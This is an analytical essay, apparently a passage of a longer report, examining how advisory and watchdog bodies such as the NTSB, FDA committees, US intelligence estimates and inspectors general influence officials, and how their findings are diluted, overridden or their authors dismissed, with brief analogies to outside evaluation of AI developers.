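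According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year*, the Board's overall acceptance rate was 80.5% in 1988 and 82.2% in 2008, and it stayed within or very close to that range in the years between. The rate is probably this steady because of how it is calculated, since it appears to cover every recommendation since the Board's creation in 1967. AIN's *NTSB* (2007) put the total at more than 12,100, of which 989 were still open. With a total that large, 130 consecutive refusals in one year would lower the rate by only about one percentage point.

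Figures for a single year don't show how often that year's advice was followed. In 2025 the Board issued 131 recommendations and closed 76, 67 of them (88%) as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. Most of those closures probably concern advice from earlier years, and disputed recommendations can stay open for a long time. The FAA's record is worse. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* analysed 1,396 recommendations to the agency since 2000 and found that nearly a quarter had ended in action the Board considered unacceptable or had been replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash. InvestigateTV blamed cost and competing priorities for the long delays.

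The duty to reply makes refusals visible but does not prevent them. Since at least 1990 the NTSB has urged the FAA to require safety seats for children under two, who can fly on an adult's lap. The FAA has declined, arguing that some families would drive rather than pay for an extra ticket, and that more children would die on the roads than the seats would save in the air. The NTSB does not formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations, so it is poorly placed to answer this objection. The FAA may well be right, and a decision-maker who has to consider other risks should sometimes reject the advice of a body that examines only one.

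Other recommendations succeed only after many years. After an accident in Connecticut in 1969, the Board began asking for automatic systems that stop trains before they collide. Congress made them compulsory on many lines in 2008, a month after a head-on collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. A simple tally counts this recommendation, which took half a century to carry out, the same as one adopted in a month.

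The Board relies mainly on publicity in place of formal power. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people, and a year later the Board issued 50 recommendations. In July 2026, Homendy (2026), *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, drew public attention to those still open. The Board can do this because the public pays attention to plane crashes, whereas an adviser warning of a disaster that has not yet happened has less to cite.

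### What inspectors general leave open

An agency head must also decide within six months how to respond to an inspector general's audit recommendation, and must finish carrying out that decision within a year. If the agency misses the one-year deadline, the inspector general reports this to Congress twice a year until the work is complete.

Staff of the House oversight committee counted almost 17,000 open recommendations across the federal government at the end of 2012, up from about 11,000 in 2009. But the number of open recommendations is a poor measure of how well agencies respond. Suppose an inspector general makes 100 recommendations a year and the agency adopts every one after three years. About 300 will be open at any time. If a second agency refuses 90 out of 100 within a month, and its inspector general gives up and closes them, only a few will be open at any time. The second agency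 looks far better by this measure, although it rejects most of the advice.

The GAO, Congress's auditor, uses a fairer method for its own recommendations. It checks what share of each year's recommendations agencies have carried out four years later, usually between 70% and 80%. Every recommendation gets the same amount of time, and refusals count as failures. But correcting a form still counts as much as rebuilding a computer system.

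Adoption probably depends mostly on how much a recommendation requires. An official can correct a form without new money or anyone's permission, but a new computer system may need both, and a change in the law requires an act of Congress. If so, an inspector general can raise the adoption rate by asking for less. Deadlines help most when somebody outside the agency enforces them. Otherwise an agency head can wait for Congress to lose interest or for the inspector general to leave. Presidents have dismissed several inspectors general.

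### From agreement to influence

Some agreement between advisers and officials would occur even if neither took any notice of the other. By November 2022, the new drugs that Daval and colleagues followed had received positive votes in 71% of cases, and the FDA had approved 78% of them. If the votes and the approvals had been unrelated, they would still have matched about 62% of the time:

(0.71 × 0.78) + (0.29 × 0.22) ≈ 0.62

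The baseline for the observed 88% is therefore 62%, not zero. The 26-point difference shows that votes and decisions are related, but not that one causes the other. The committee and the FDA's own reviewers study the same trials, so a drug that clearly works will convince both.

Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high agreement. The advisers may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may organise the committee to favour the decision it wants. The agency has some room to do this, since it chooses the questions and temporary voting members join the permanent ones for particular meetings. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes these temporary appointments.

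Advisers who choose what to recommend may also censor themselves, as Aghion and Tirole warned. An inspector general who knows that an agency will never replace its accounting system may recommend more training instead. The agency accepts, so the adoption rate rises even though the advice is less useful. The same weakness affects any body that publishes a count of accepted recommendations, including Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts.

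The simplest improvement would be to record what officials intended to do before they heard the advice. Before each committee meeting, the FDA staff in charge could write down whether they expected to approve the drug and how confident they were, and seal the answer until after the decision. Researchers could then count how often the officials changed their minds, and whether they moved towards the committee's advice. Staff might be less candid if they expected outsiders to read these records, so it would be better to release them only in bulk and some years later.

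That would still leave out drugs on which the FDA did not consult a committee. To measure the effect of consulting committees, the FDA could define a group of borderline applications and send a random half to committees. Differences between the two halves in approvals, label warnings and requirements for further trials would show what the committees added. Those differences would also include changes that companies made because they expected public questioning.

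Past votes offer an easier way to test whether the majority itself affects the FDA's decisions. A drug that wins by 7 votes to 6 is probably much like one that loses by 6 to 7, so a large gap in approval rates between narrow winners and narrow losers would suggest that it does. Balasubramanyan and colleagues made a similar comparison between banks just above and just below a legal threshold. The gap may be small, since Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA disagreed with committees more often when their members were divided. Even then, officials may have learned something from the meeting if they read a 7–6 vote as a sign of uncertainty rather than as an instruction.

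None of these methods shows whether the advice was good. To find out, researchers would need to follow the drugs on which the committee and the FDA disagreed and check whether later trials showed a benefit or safety problems emerged. This is harder when the FDA refuses a drug, because too few patients then take it to reveal its harms and benefits.

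## Case histories of intelligence estimates

Inquiries, leaks and declassified papers show much of what happens to a US intelligence finding between the first draft and the decision, which counts of accepted advice leave out. In a few cases, outsiders can compare what analysts first wrote with what the government published and with what the president had already decided.

### How the agencies write an estimate

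A national intelligence estimate usually begins with a request from senior officials or Congress, though the National Intelligence Council can also start one itself. The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007) describes the steps that follow:

1. A national intelligence officer, the council member responsible for the subject, sets the questions, the drafters and the schedule, and asks the agencies to comment on them.
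2. One or more analysts write a draft, which the council criticises.
3. Representatives of the agencies go through the text together line by line and attach a level of confidence to each key judgement. The CIA's clandestine service checks that the draft doesn't rely on sources it has withdrawn or come to doubt.
4. The heads of the agencies approve the text, and officials then brief the president.

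All this normally takes at least several months. The key judgements go at the front, and many readers get no further.

An agency that disagrees can state its own view in the text or in a footnote, but it has no absolute right to do so, because the law calls for alternative views "whenever the Council considers appropriate", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*. The conclusions remain the official position of the Director of National Intelligence or, before 2005, of the Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the CIA. John McLaughlin, who oversaw estimates as the CIA's deputy director, complained that agencies watered down judgements in negotiation. Recording dissent is a partial remedy, because an agency that can put its disagreement on paper has less reason to hold out for vague wording.

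### Kent and Gates on distance

Analysts have argued since the 1940s about how closely they should work with the people they advise. Sherman Kent, a historian who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s and 1960s, warned that analysts who get too close to policymakers lose their objectivity. Robert Gates, who led the agency's analysts in the 1980s and later ran the CIA, replied that policymakers don't read analysis that ignores the questions they face. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee 2026) places good analysis somewhere between the two. Kent's own view was not far from this, since his 1949 book on strategic intelligence also asked that analysts be close enough to policy to get guidance from it.

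Curlee, a former CIA analyst who served in the White House under Joe Biden and Donald Trump, describes an incident that supports Kent's view. In Baghdad in 2005, an hour before a general was due to speak to the president, he sat down at her laptop, deleted a graph of rising attacks and told her to print the result, which she did. Gates's own career also supports Kent's view. At his confirmation hearings in 1991, former colleagues accused him of slanting analysis of the Soviet Union to suit the Reagan administration, which he denied.

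The Gulf War is the best evidence for Gates's side. In late 1990, intelligence assessments predicted that a war to expel Iraq from Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several senators voted against the war largely because of this prediction, but the ground fighting was over in days. According to a source cited by the Congressional Research Service, a former Senate Intelligence Committee staff member said that nobody had given the committee information about American capabilities, such as stealth aircraft. Distance from military planning had made the advice less accurate as well as less relevant.

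### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

In August 2002, Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. The White House had not asked for an intelligence estimate. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for one in September, as a vote on war approached. The agencies delivered it within four weeks, on 1 October.

The key judgements were that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, as well as missiles that exceeded United Nations limits, and that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade "if left unchecked". After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

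The nuclear judgement depended heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes probably had another purpose, but agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed more broadly. It wrote that Iraq's activities did not add up to "a compelling case" for an integrated effort to get nuclear weapons, that the tubes were more likely for artillery rockets, and that reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious". The White House declassified this dissent in July 2003.

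The bureau was right, but most of its doubts disappeared on the way to the public:

- The estimate itself stated too much as fact. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of its major key judgements either overstated the underlying reports or lacked support in them, as the Council on Foreign Relations recounts in *National Intelligence Estimates*.
- Days later the CIA published a white paper based on the estimate. It dropped phrases such as "we judge", which had marked statements as opinion. It also reduced the dispute over the tubes to a remark that "some" specialists disagreed, so readers could not tell that the sceptics included the centrifuge experts.
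- On 7 October, President George W. Bush told an audience in Cincinnati that Iraq had tried to buy tubes for centrifuges, and left out the disagreement altogether.

Congress authorised the war on 10 and 11 October. Treverton writes in *CIA Support to Policymakers* (2013) that the white paper became a central argument in the debate, aimed especially at reluctant Democrats. Members of Congress could have read the classified version, which included the dissents, but the Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read past its five-page summary. Bob Graham, the committee's chairman, knew the full text and voted against the war. An AI developer that summarises an outside evaluator's report in its own launch document could likewise omit the caveats.

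### Whether officials pressed the analysts

Two inquiries into the pre-war intelligence on Iraq's weapons looked for political pressure on analysts and did not find it. The Senate committee's 2004 report found no evidence that officials had tried to coerce analysts into changing their judgements. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements. It reported that no analyst had admitted to changing a judgement under pressure, but added that analysts worked in an environment that did not encourage scepticism.

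These findings are weaker than they look because both inquiries relied largely on asking analysts whether they had given way to pressure. The forensic experts whom Murrie and colleagues tested also thought themselves mostly free of bias. The CIA's ombudsman for complaints of politicisation told the Senate committee that the administration's "hammering" on Iraq was harder than anything he had seen in 32 years at the agency. The Robb-Silberman commission also had no mandate to examine how officials had used the intelligence, and the Senate committee left that question to a later report.

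Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the Middle East before the Iraq war, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the administration had decided on war for other reasons and used intelligence to justify the decision in public. By his account, it went to war without asking for a strategic assessment of any aspect of Iraq. His office produced some anyway, and in January 2003 the National Intelligence Council warned that building a stable government after Saddam would be long and difficult. Pillar has an interest in making this argument, because it shifts blame from the agencies to the White House. But the order of events supports him, since Cheney declared that there was no doubt Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before anyone had requested the estimate.

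Pillar also thought political pressure had distorted the analysis. He compared it to a strong wind that always blew in one direction, so that analysts leaned with it, perhaps without noticing. The political scientist Robert Jervis doubted that this pressure explains much of the error. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he pointed out that foreign intelligence services with no reason to please Bush also believed Iraq had the weapons. American analysts also resisted claims about Iraq's supposed alliance with al-Qaeda, where the pressure was strongest. Jervis thought the main fault was that analysts found the weapons claim so plausible that they read missing evidence as proof of concealment.

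Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2011) gives politics a larger role. In Curlee's summary, a leader who oversells a policy stakes his credibility on a threat and then needs the analysis to match. Jervis and Rovner partly answer different questions. A sincere shared belief explains why nearly everyone thought Iraq was armed, but it explains less well why the agencies sounded so certain just when the White House needed public support. Political pressure could explain that certainty, but so could new evidence, which included the tubes and the testimony of an informant known as Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile biological weapons laboratories.

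The Iraq estimate was therefore distorted, whether by politics, habit or haste, and the president used it to persuade other people rather than to make his own decision. This was common, according to a 2004 internal review for the head of the CIA, which found that estimates had rarely carried great weight in policy debates, although "customers have often used them to promote their own agendas". Correcting one failure would not have corrected the other. A more accurate estimate would have deprived the administration of its best public argument but probably not changed the president's mind, and a president who studied the existing one with an open mind would have been misinformed.

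### Vietnam, 1967

The dispute over enemy strength in Vietnam left a written record of motive, whereas the Iraq inquiries had to infer pressure from the general atmosphere. In 1967 the US military command in Saigon was telling the press that the enemy had about 299,000 people. Samuel Adams, a CIA analyst who worked from captured documents, thought the true figure was far higher, mainly because the command undercounted part-time village militias. A draft estimate that included them came to more than 400,000.

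In August General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander, cabled Washington to object. He wrote that the command had been projecting an "image of success" and that no caveats would stop the press from drawing a gloomy conclusion from the larger number. After months of argument, the agencies settled on 223,000 to 248,000 for the enemy's military forces and described the militias without giving a figure. The command had won, and the compromise was about which categories to count rather than about evidence.

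Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, accepted this. Adams did not, but only agencies could record dissents in footnotes, so he could not add one once his own agency had settled. Two months after the estimate appeared, the Tet Offensive struck cities across South Vietnam, and Curlee argues that its scale exposed the suppressed numbers.

The command could reasonably have left the militias out of a measure of military strength. They had few weapons and rarely left their villages, and most of the Tet attackers came from units that the estimate had counted. But the reason Abrams gave in his cable had nothing to do with what the militias could do in battle. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the Vietnam estimate comes close to a proven case of capture. Curlee calls such direct manipulation the easiest kind to recognise and perhaps the rarest.

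### Iran, 2007

Congress passed a law requiring an intelligence estimate on Iran because some members feared that Bush was preparing for another war. A near-final draft in June 2007 repeated the agencies' earlier view that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. After new intelligence arrived, the council re-examined the evidence and considered whether Iran had planted the new information. The final text ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes, and opened with the council's high-confidence judgment that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003.

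Analysts had tried to learn from the mistakes in the Iraq estimate. The key judgements defined words such as "probably" and displayed disagreements prominently. For example, the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered Iran's entire weapons programme.

On 27 November the agency heads decided to keep the estimate secret, but Bush overruled them within days. According to Treverton, he expected a leak. The United States had also cited its earlier judgement for years when asking other governments to act against Iran, so it arguably owed them the new one. Bush later wrote in his memoirs that the estimate "had a big impact—and not a good one". He said it had tied his hands, because he could not explain bombing a programme that his own agencies believed had stopped.

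That is unusually direct evidence of influence, but nobody knows whether Bush would otherwise have ordered an attack, and a former president may find it convenient to blame analysts for a war he did not start. Bush also said that support for new sanctions faded in Europe, Russia and China, yet the UN Security Council tightened sanctions in March 2008.

The estimate had this effect because it was public, and its caveats were lost in public discussion, much as the Iraq estimate's had been. Few people noticed a footnote explaining that the halted "program" meant weapon design and secret enrichment. The term excluded the declared enrichment plants, which were the main target of American policy and would determine how soon Iran could build a bomb. Treverton traces the problem to a rule introduced after Iraq that analysts should call attention to any judgement that had changed. So they put the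 change first, in a text for experts who already knew about the enrichment plants. He advises writing key judgements as if everyone will read them.

John Bolton, a former ambassador to the UN, suggested that the estimate's writers had either meant to block a tougher policy or failed to see that their work would do so. Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, had spent several afternoons questioning the two officials responsible for it and was satisfied they had proved their case. Senior intelligence officials kept repeating the estimate's main finding until at least early 2012.

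### Tren de Aragua, 2025

In late January 2025, days after Trump returned to office, his aide Stephen Miller asked whether Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. Curlee, who passed the request to the council, noticed that its wording closely matched the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that lets a president remove citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it. The council replied with a memorandum, which is shorter than a full estimate but which the agencies also coordinate. CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise* and reporting by Savage, Barnes and Haberman of the New York Times give this sequence of events.

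| 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February | The council finds that Venezuela's government is not directing the gang's activities in the United States. |
| 15 March | Trump proclaims that it is, and invokes the act to deport alleged members. |
| 20 March | The New York Times reveals the memorandum. |
| 24 March | Joe Kent, chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, tells the council to "rethink" it. |
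| 3 April | Joe Kent asks for rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and Trump. |
| 7 April | A second memorandum reaches the same conclusion. |
| 5 May | The government releases the second memorandum after a freedom of information request. |
| Mid-May | Gabbard dismisses the council's acting head, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. |

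In his email of 3 April, Joe Kent named the political interests he wanted to protect, so it is hard to accept that he asked the council to look at the question again for innocent reasons alone. CSIS, a think tank in Washington, points out that officials often make such requests of analysts. On an innocent reading, Kent wanted the council to take into account new interviews with detained migrants that had come in since the first memorandum. His defenders say he only wanted the council to show more of what it knew.

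Collins accepted some of the edits, and Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* judges that the second version softened the language. That version still said that Venezuela's government was "not directing" the gang's movement to the United States or its operations there. FBI analysts agreed, but added that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies. Most other agencies distrusted the evidence for this claim, which came from detained migrants who may have had reasons to make it. Joe Kent seems to have been pleased with the result and ordered it declassified.

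The attempt to change the finding therefore mostly failed, but this hardly affected the decision, because Trump had already signed a proclamation that contradicted the first memorandum. The finding was more useful outside the White House. In June 2025, lawyers for Venezuelan detainees asked a federal appeals court to add the memorandum to the record (ACLU, *Petitioners-Appellants' Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record*, 2025). Courts had begun to block the deportations before the government released the memorandum, so its effect on the courts is hard to judge.

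### The case for ending politicisation

Gabbard's office said the dismissals would end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. Her deputy chief of staff called the two officials "Biden holdovers" who had politicised it themselves, according to Nextgov's *US spy chief fires heads of intelligence body*.

The administration's general complaint has some basis. Somebody did leak a classified memorandum that embarrassed the president. A CIA review in 2025 also found faults in the 2016 assessment that Russia had interfered to help elect Trump. Its drafters rushed, shared the draft with too few people, and included a dossier of unverified allegations over the objections of senior analysts. A bipartisan Senate investigation nevertheless supported the assessment. Career officials have opinions, and a director who appoints the council may reasonably want leaders she trusts.

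The public accusation against Collins and Langan-Riekhof included no example of anything they had slanted. Even the FBI, the one dissenter, shared their main conclusion, and the only known request to fit the text to anyone's political interests came from Gabbard's staff. In *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, Betts considers the charges from both parties and finds that abuses on Trump's side far outweigh analysts' lapses. No document states Gabbard's motive for dismissing the pair, so it has to be inferred, but punishment for their finding fits the facts better than the official reason.

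In February 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe withdrew, or ordered major revisions to, 19 reports that, according to the CIA (2026), fell short of its standards and were not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected them from hundreds produced over the previous decade. The agency published redacted versions of three, which dated from the Biden, Obama and first Trump administrations. These covered women in white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic.

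Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, found that the report on extremism had held up well. The report warned in 2021 that women were taking on new roles in propaganda and recruitment, and in 2025 a court sentenced an American woman to 30 years for crimes that included soliciting murders through such a network. The report's accuracy doesn't entirely answer the administration's objection. Former officials who defended the three reports said the reports simply reflected the priorities of earlier administrations, and bias can enter through the choice of subject, as Pei's model predicts. But a poor choice of subject doesn't justify withdrawing a sound report, since the administration can commission others on different subjects.

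The reviewers were also badly placed to judge neutrality. The board included Devin Nunes, a former congressman known for disputing the agencies' findings on Russia, and Katie Miller, who is married to Stephen Miller. *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, objected that intelligence professionals, not political appointees, should make such judgements. Nobody outside the government can assess the 16 reports that remain secret.

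### What the safeguards protected

After the Iraq war, Congress and the intelligence agencies added protections against a repeat. A 2007 directive requires analysts at all the agencies to be objective, describe their sources, explain their uncertainty and ignore political considerations. An ombudsman in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence hears complaints that someone has distorted the analysis.

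The standards seem to have helped protect the text of the Tren de Aragua memorandum. It set out its evidence, spent half a page explaining why agencies disagreed about sources, and listed what would change the analysts' minds. An official who wanted a different answer would have had to rewrite the reasoning in front of several agencies. But the standards bind analysts, not their superiors, and they did not protect Collins's job. Ratcliffe cited them as grounds for the withdrawals. The ombudsman's office, which Curlee calls "a complaint box held by the perpetrator", reports to the leadership that may be applying the pressure.

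Recorded dissent has a mixed history. In 2002 it preserved the right answer about Iraq's nuclear programme, though only readers who reached the dissent would have seen it. It did not help with the errors about chemical and biological weapons, because the State Department's bureau shared the common view on those. Officials can also use a dissent to reject the majority view. In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the agencies were wrong about Venezuela and cited the FBI's view. That use is legitimate provided readers can see why the other agencies disagreed, as they could in the released memorandum.

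Curlee proposes requiring a director who withdraws a report to give Congress written reasons and preserve any dissents. She would also require written notice to Congress when a director removes the council's leaders, and would give the ombudsman the protections of an inspector general, although presidents have dismissed inspectors general too. Just Security suggests recording the wording of an assessment before political appointees edit it. This would take little effort and make distortion much easier to prove. But it would have made little difference to the proclamation of 15 March, which took no account of a memorandum that nobody had yet asked the council to change.

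Fear may also keep some findings out of drafts. Two former officials and a current one told Reuters that some analysts now avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House's views, The Jerusalem Post's *US intelligence sharing on Iran, global threats slowing down under Donald Trump* reported in November 2026. The officials did not name the subjects, and safeguards that work on finished text cannot record what an analyst never wrote. Still, Just Security's *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants* cites reports that Trump received warnings about the risks of joining Israel's war against Iran, which he joined anyway in February 2026.

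The council has since been weakened by reduced help from the CIA, which supplies many of its drafters. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reports that the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the council in 2025, during a feud with Gabbard's office, and had only partly resumed by November 2026. A CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully". Gabbard resigned in June, but five months later *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (Intelligence Online, 2026) reported that the CIA was still reluctant to lend analysts to the council under her successor, Jay Clayton. As a result, decision-makers receive fewer reports that combine the agencies' views and show where they disagree.

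## Case histories of dismissed inspectors general and science advisers

A president must tell Congress the reasons for dismissing an inspector general, a requirement that did not apply when Gabbard dismissed the leaders of the intelligence council. The mass dismissals of inspectors general in 2025 therefore show how much this kind of legal protection helps. Science advisers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and on the federal vaccine committee, who have no such protection, lost their seats in similar ways.

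### What the law promises an inspector general

The Inspector General Act of 1978 and its later amendments contain four main protections:

1. Dual reporting has deadlines. Every six months the agency head receives a report on what the office found and which recommendations remain open. The head has 30 days to send it to Congress and another 60 to publish it, and may not edit it.
2. The inspector general can demand the agency's records, and in most agencies the head cannot stop an audit or investigation.
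3. The president must tell Congress 30 days before removing an inspector general, a rule that dates from 2008. Since 2022 the notice must also give detailed reasons specific to the case.
4. When a post falls vacant, the deputy takes over. Under the 2022 amendments the president can choose somebody else, but only a senior official from an inspector general's office, and must explain the choice to Congress.

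The law does not limit the reasons for which a president may remove an inspector general. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* calls the removal protections "super-thin" and argues that inspectors general owed much of their independence to custom, which members of Congress used to defend. In 1981 Ronald Reagan dismissed every presidentially appointed inspector general, then reappointed five after both parties objected. No new president did the same for more than four decades, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*.

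### Dismissal without notice

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, by most accounts. (The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities counts 15 of the 25 Senate-confirmed inspectors general then in office.) They all received the same two-sentence email, which gave "changing priorities" as the reason, according to *Undoing Accountability* (Pasternak, 2026), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen. Trump had not notified Congress. By March 2026 he had dismissed 21, and Pasternak found no allegation of misconduct against any of them.

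Some of the later removals came soon after an inspector general had criticised an agency, or was about to:

- On 10 February 2025 Paul Martin, at the US Agency for International Development, warned that staff cuts and a funding freeze had undermined checks on $8.2 billion of unspent humanitarian aid. Trump dismissed Martin the next day.
- On 23 May René Rocque, the acting inspector general at the Department of Education, told Congress that the department was withholding documents and staff from her investigation of its job cuts. Trump replaced her 12 days later.
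- In early November Joe Allen, the acting inspector general at the federal housing regulator, was preparing to tell Congress that the agency was not cooperating. Trump removed him before he sent the letter.

Martin survived the first round of dismissals but lost his job one day after his warning, and two more officials then lost their posts around the time they complained to Congress. Coincidence seems unlikely to explain all three cases. The timing alone does not prove retaliation, though. Trump was also dismissing inspectors general who had published nothing against his administration, so Martin might have lost his job anyway.

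Eight of the officials dismissed in January sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, as Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reported. Courts usually order such a remedy only to prevent irreparable harm. If Trump had followed the law, the eight would have kept their jobs for another 30 days, and Reyes held that losing that time was not irreparable. A month later Trump dismissed the inspector general of the Export-Import Bank, again without proper notice or a reason.

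The notice rule protected nobody's job, because a president who ignores it loses little. An AI evaluator whose contract promised only a month's notice before termination would have similarly little protection.

### Vacancies, money and staff

The rule on vacancies has worked better. Executive Functions found that the acting inspectors general whom Trump chose in place of deputies all seemed to come from the permitted group, and that he had written to Congress about each one. In the letters, he insisted that they were not "a concession that the Congress can limit my power to remove any officer". Even so, career officials run most of the offices. But the rule only limits who can fill a vacancy and doesn't protect that person from removal. Rocque and Allen were both acting inspectors general, and Trump could replace either of them overnight with another eligible official.

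Another campaign group, CREW, counted 29 vacancies among 72 inspector general posts at the end of 2025 (*By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*). The vacancies included 55% of the 38 posts that the president fills. Earlier presidents share some of the blame, because the Treasury has had no confirmed inspector general since 2019.

At the start of October 2025 the White House budget office also withheld funds from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which trains inspectors general's staff, hosts their websites and investigates complaints against them. The council sent 25 employees home, and several websites where whistleblowers could report wrongdoing went offline. After two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Susan Collins, protested, the budget office released part of the money.

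Congress has protected the budgets of inspectors general. Trump asked for cuts of up to 30% for the 2026 fiscal year, but Congress rejected many of his largest proposed cuts to agencies, according to Government Executive (2026). The Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* found that average funding for inspector general offices had not fallen since 2024.

The inspector general offices lost staff anyway, through resignation payments, hiring freezes and the threat of layoffs. Congress cannot easily make an agency hire the auditors it has approved money for. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) reports that by the end of May 2026 the average office in a Cabinet department was 19% smaller than in December 2024. The administration had not planned to reach that level until September 2027.

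### Replacements

By early 2026 the Senate had confirmed eight of Trump's nominees for inspector general. Pasternak cites a count that six had held political or policy jobs under Trump. At least three had worked for the head of the agency they now oversee. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) gives the example of Cheryl Mason, who was senior adviser to the Secretary of Veterans Affairs before becoming that department's inspector general. Her fellow inspectors general have since elected her to lead their council. Thomas March Bell, the inspector general for health, told senators that he would "support the initiatives of President Trump" and the health secretary.

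Some of the new inspectors general have been cautious about investigating the administration. Platte Moring, the Pentagon's inspector general, froze a staff proposal to examine military strikes on boats suspected of carrying cocaine. He wanted to consult the department's leaders first and worried that the review could become political. But inspectors general with political backgrounds have not always been lenient. Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, investigated Trump's labour secretary over travel fraud and other alleged misconduct, and her chief of staff resigned.

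Joseph Cuffari, whom Trump had appointed inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security in his first term, investigated a $220 million advertising campaign under its secretary, Kristi Noem. The department revoked or denied his office's access to at least eight databases. Its lawyer asked for a list of all his current work and suggested that the secretary could shut investigations down. The law gives the secretary this power only over a few sensitive subjects, such as intelligence. In March 2026 Cuffari told Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office. Members of both parties questioned Noem about the campaign, and Trump then dismissed her over it.

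Rocque had made a similar complaint to Congress nine months earlier and lost her job. Executive Functions suggests that Cuffari may have succeeded because the White House already wanted Noem gone. It attributes a Pentagon report criticising Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, partly to a request from senators of both parties. Dual reporting seems to help most when someone powerful wants to hear the report. D'Esposito's investigation is harder to explain, because the labour secretary still appeared to have Trump's support.

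Broadwater (2026), in *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission*, reports that in the summer of 2026 several replacement inspectors general directed investigations at alleged fraud in the states instead of at the agencies they oversee. One publicly attacked the Democratic governor of California while praising Trump. States spend a great deal of federal money, so checking them for fraud is a proper part of the job. But an office that spends its time on the president's opponents has less time to examine his administration, even if everything it publishes is accurate.

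### Whether the offices now produce less

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the average Cabinet department's inspector general issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than in a typical half-year from 2020 to 2024. The Department of Education's office issued 66% fewer audits, but the offices at two other departments issued more.

The dismissals may not have caused this fall. The federal government shut down for 43 days that autumn, nearly a quarter of the period, which could explain much of the fall in any office that had to send people home. Staff losses probably mattered too. The offices at the Treasury, Education and Housing had lost the most staff, 25% to 31%, and their investigative reports fell by 54% to 59%. The pattern is striking, but it rests on three offices.

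A count of reports also doesn't show what they contain. A whistleblower at the Social Security Administration alleged that its acting inspector general had an informal policy of not contradicting the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities found few published investigations of misconduct by the administration in its first nine months, but many investigations take longer than that. The exceptions included reports by the tax inspector general on mass dismissals at the Internal Revenue Service.

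The Homeland Security inspector general's report for the six months to September 2025 took nine months to appear, about five months longer than the law allows. Government shutdowns caused part of the delay. But the agency head controls the last steps before publication, so outsiders cannot tell whether the inspector general finished a report late or the department was slow to release it.

### The case for letting presidents dismiss watchdogs

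The constitutional argument begins with Article II, which gives the executive power to the president. Inspectors general work in the executive branch, and voters can hold a president responsible for that branch only if he can remove the people who run it. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this reasoning in 2020, when it ruled that Congress could not shield the single director of a consumer protection agency from dismissal. The notice rule is a much lighter restriction, because the president can still remove any inspector general, but he must keep an official he distrusts for another month. Reyes did not decide whether the rule was constitutional.

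There is also a practical argument that an inspector general whom nobody can remove is unaccountable. Inspectors general can be lazy, vindictive or partisan, and the usual check on them is weak. In 2024 a panel of Cuffari's fellow inspectors general found that he had abused his authority and recommended that Joe Biden consider removing him, but Biden did not remove him. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the GAO has found flaws in the system for overseeing inspectors general.

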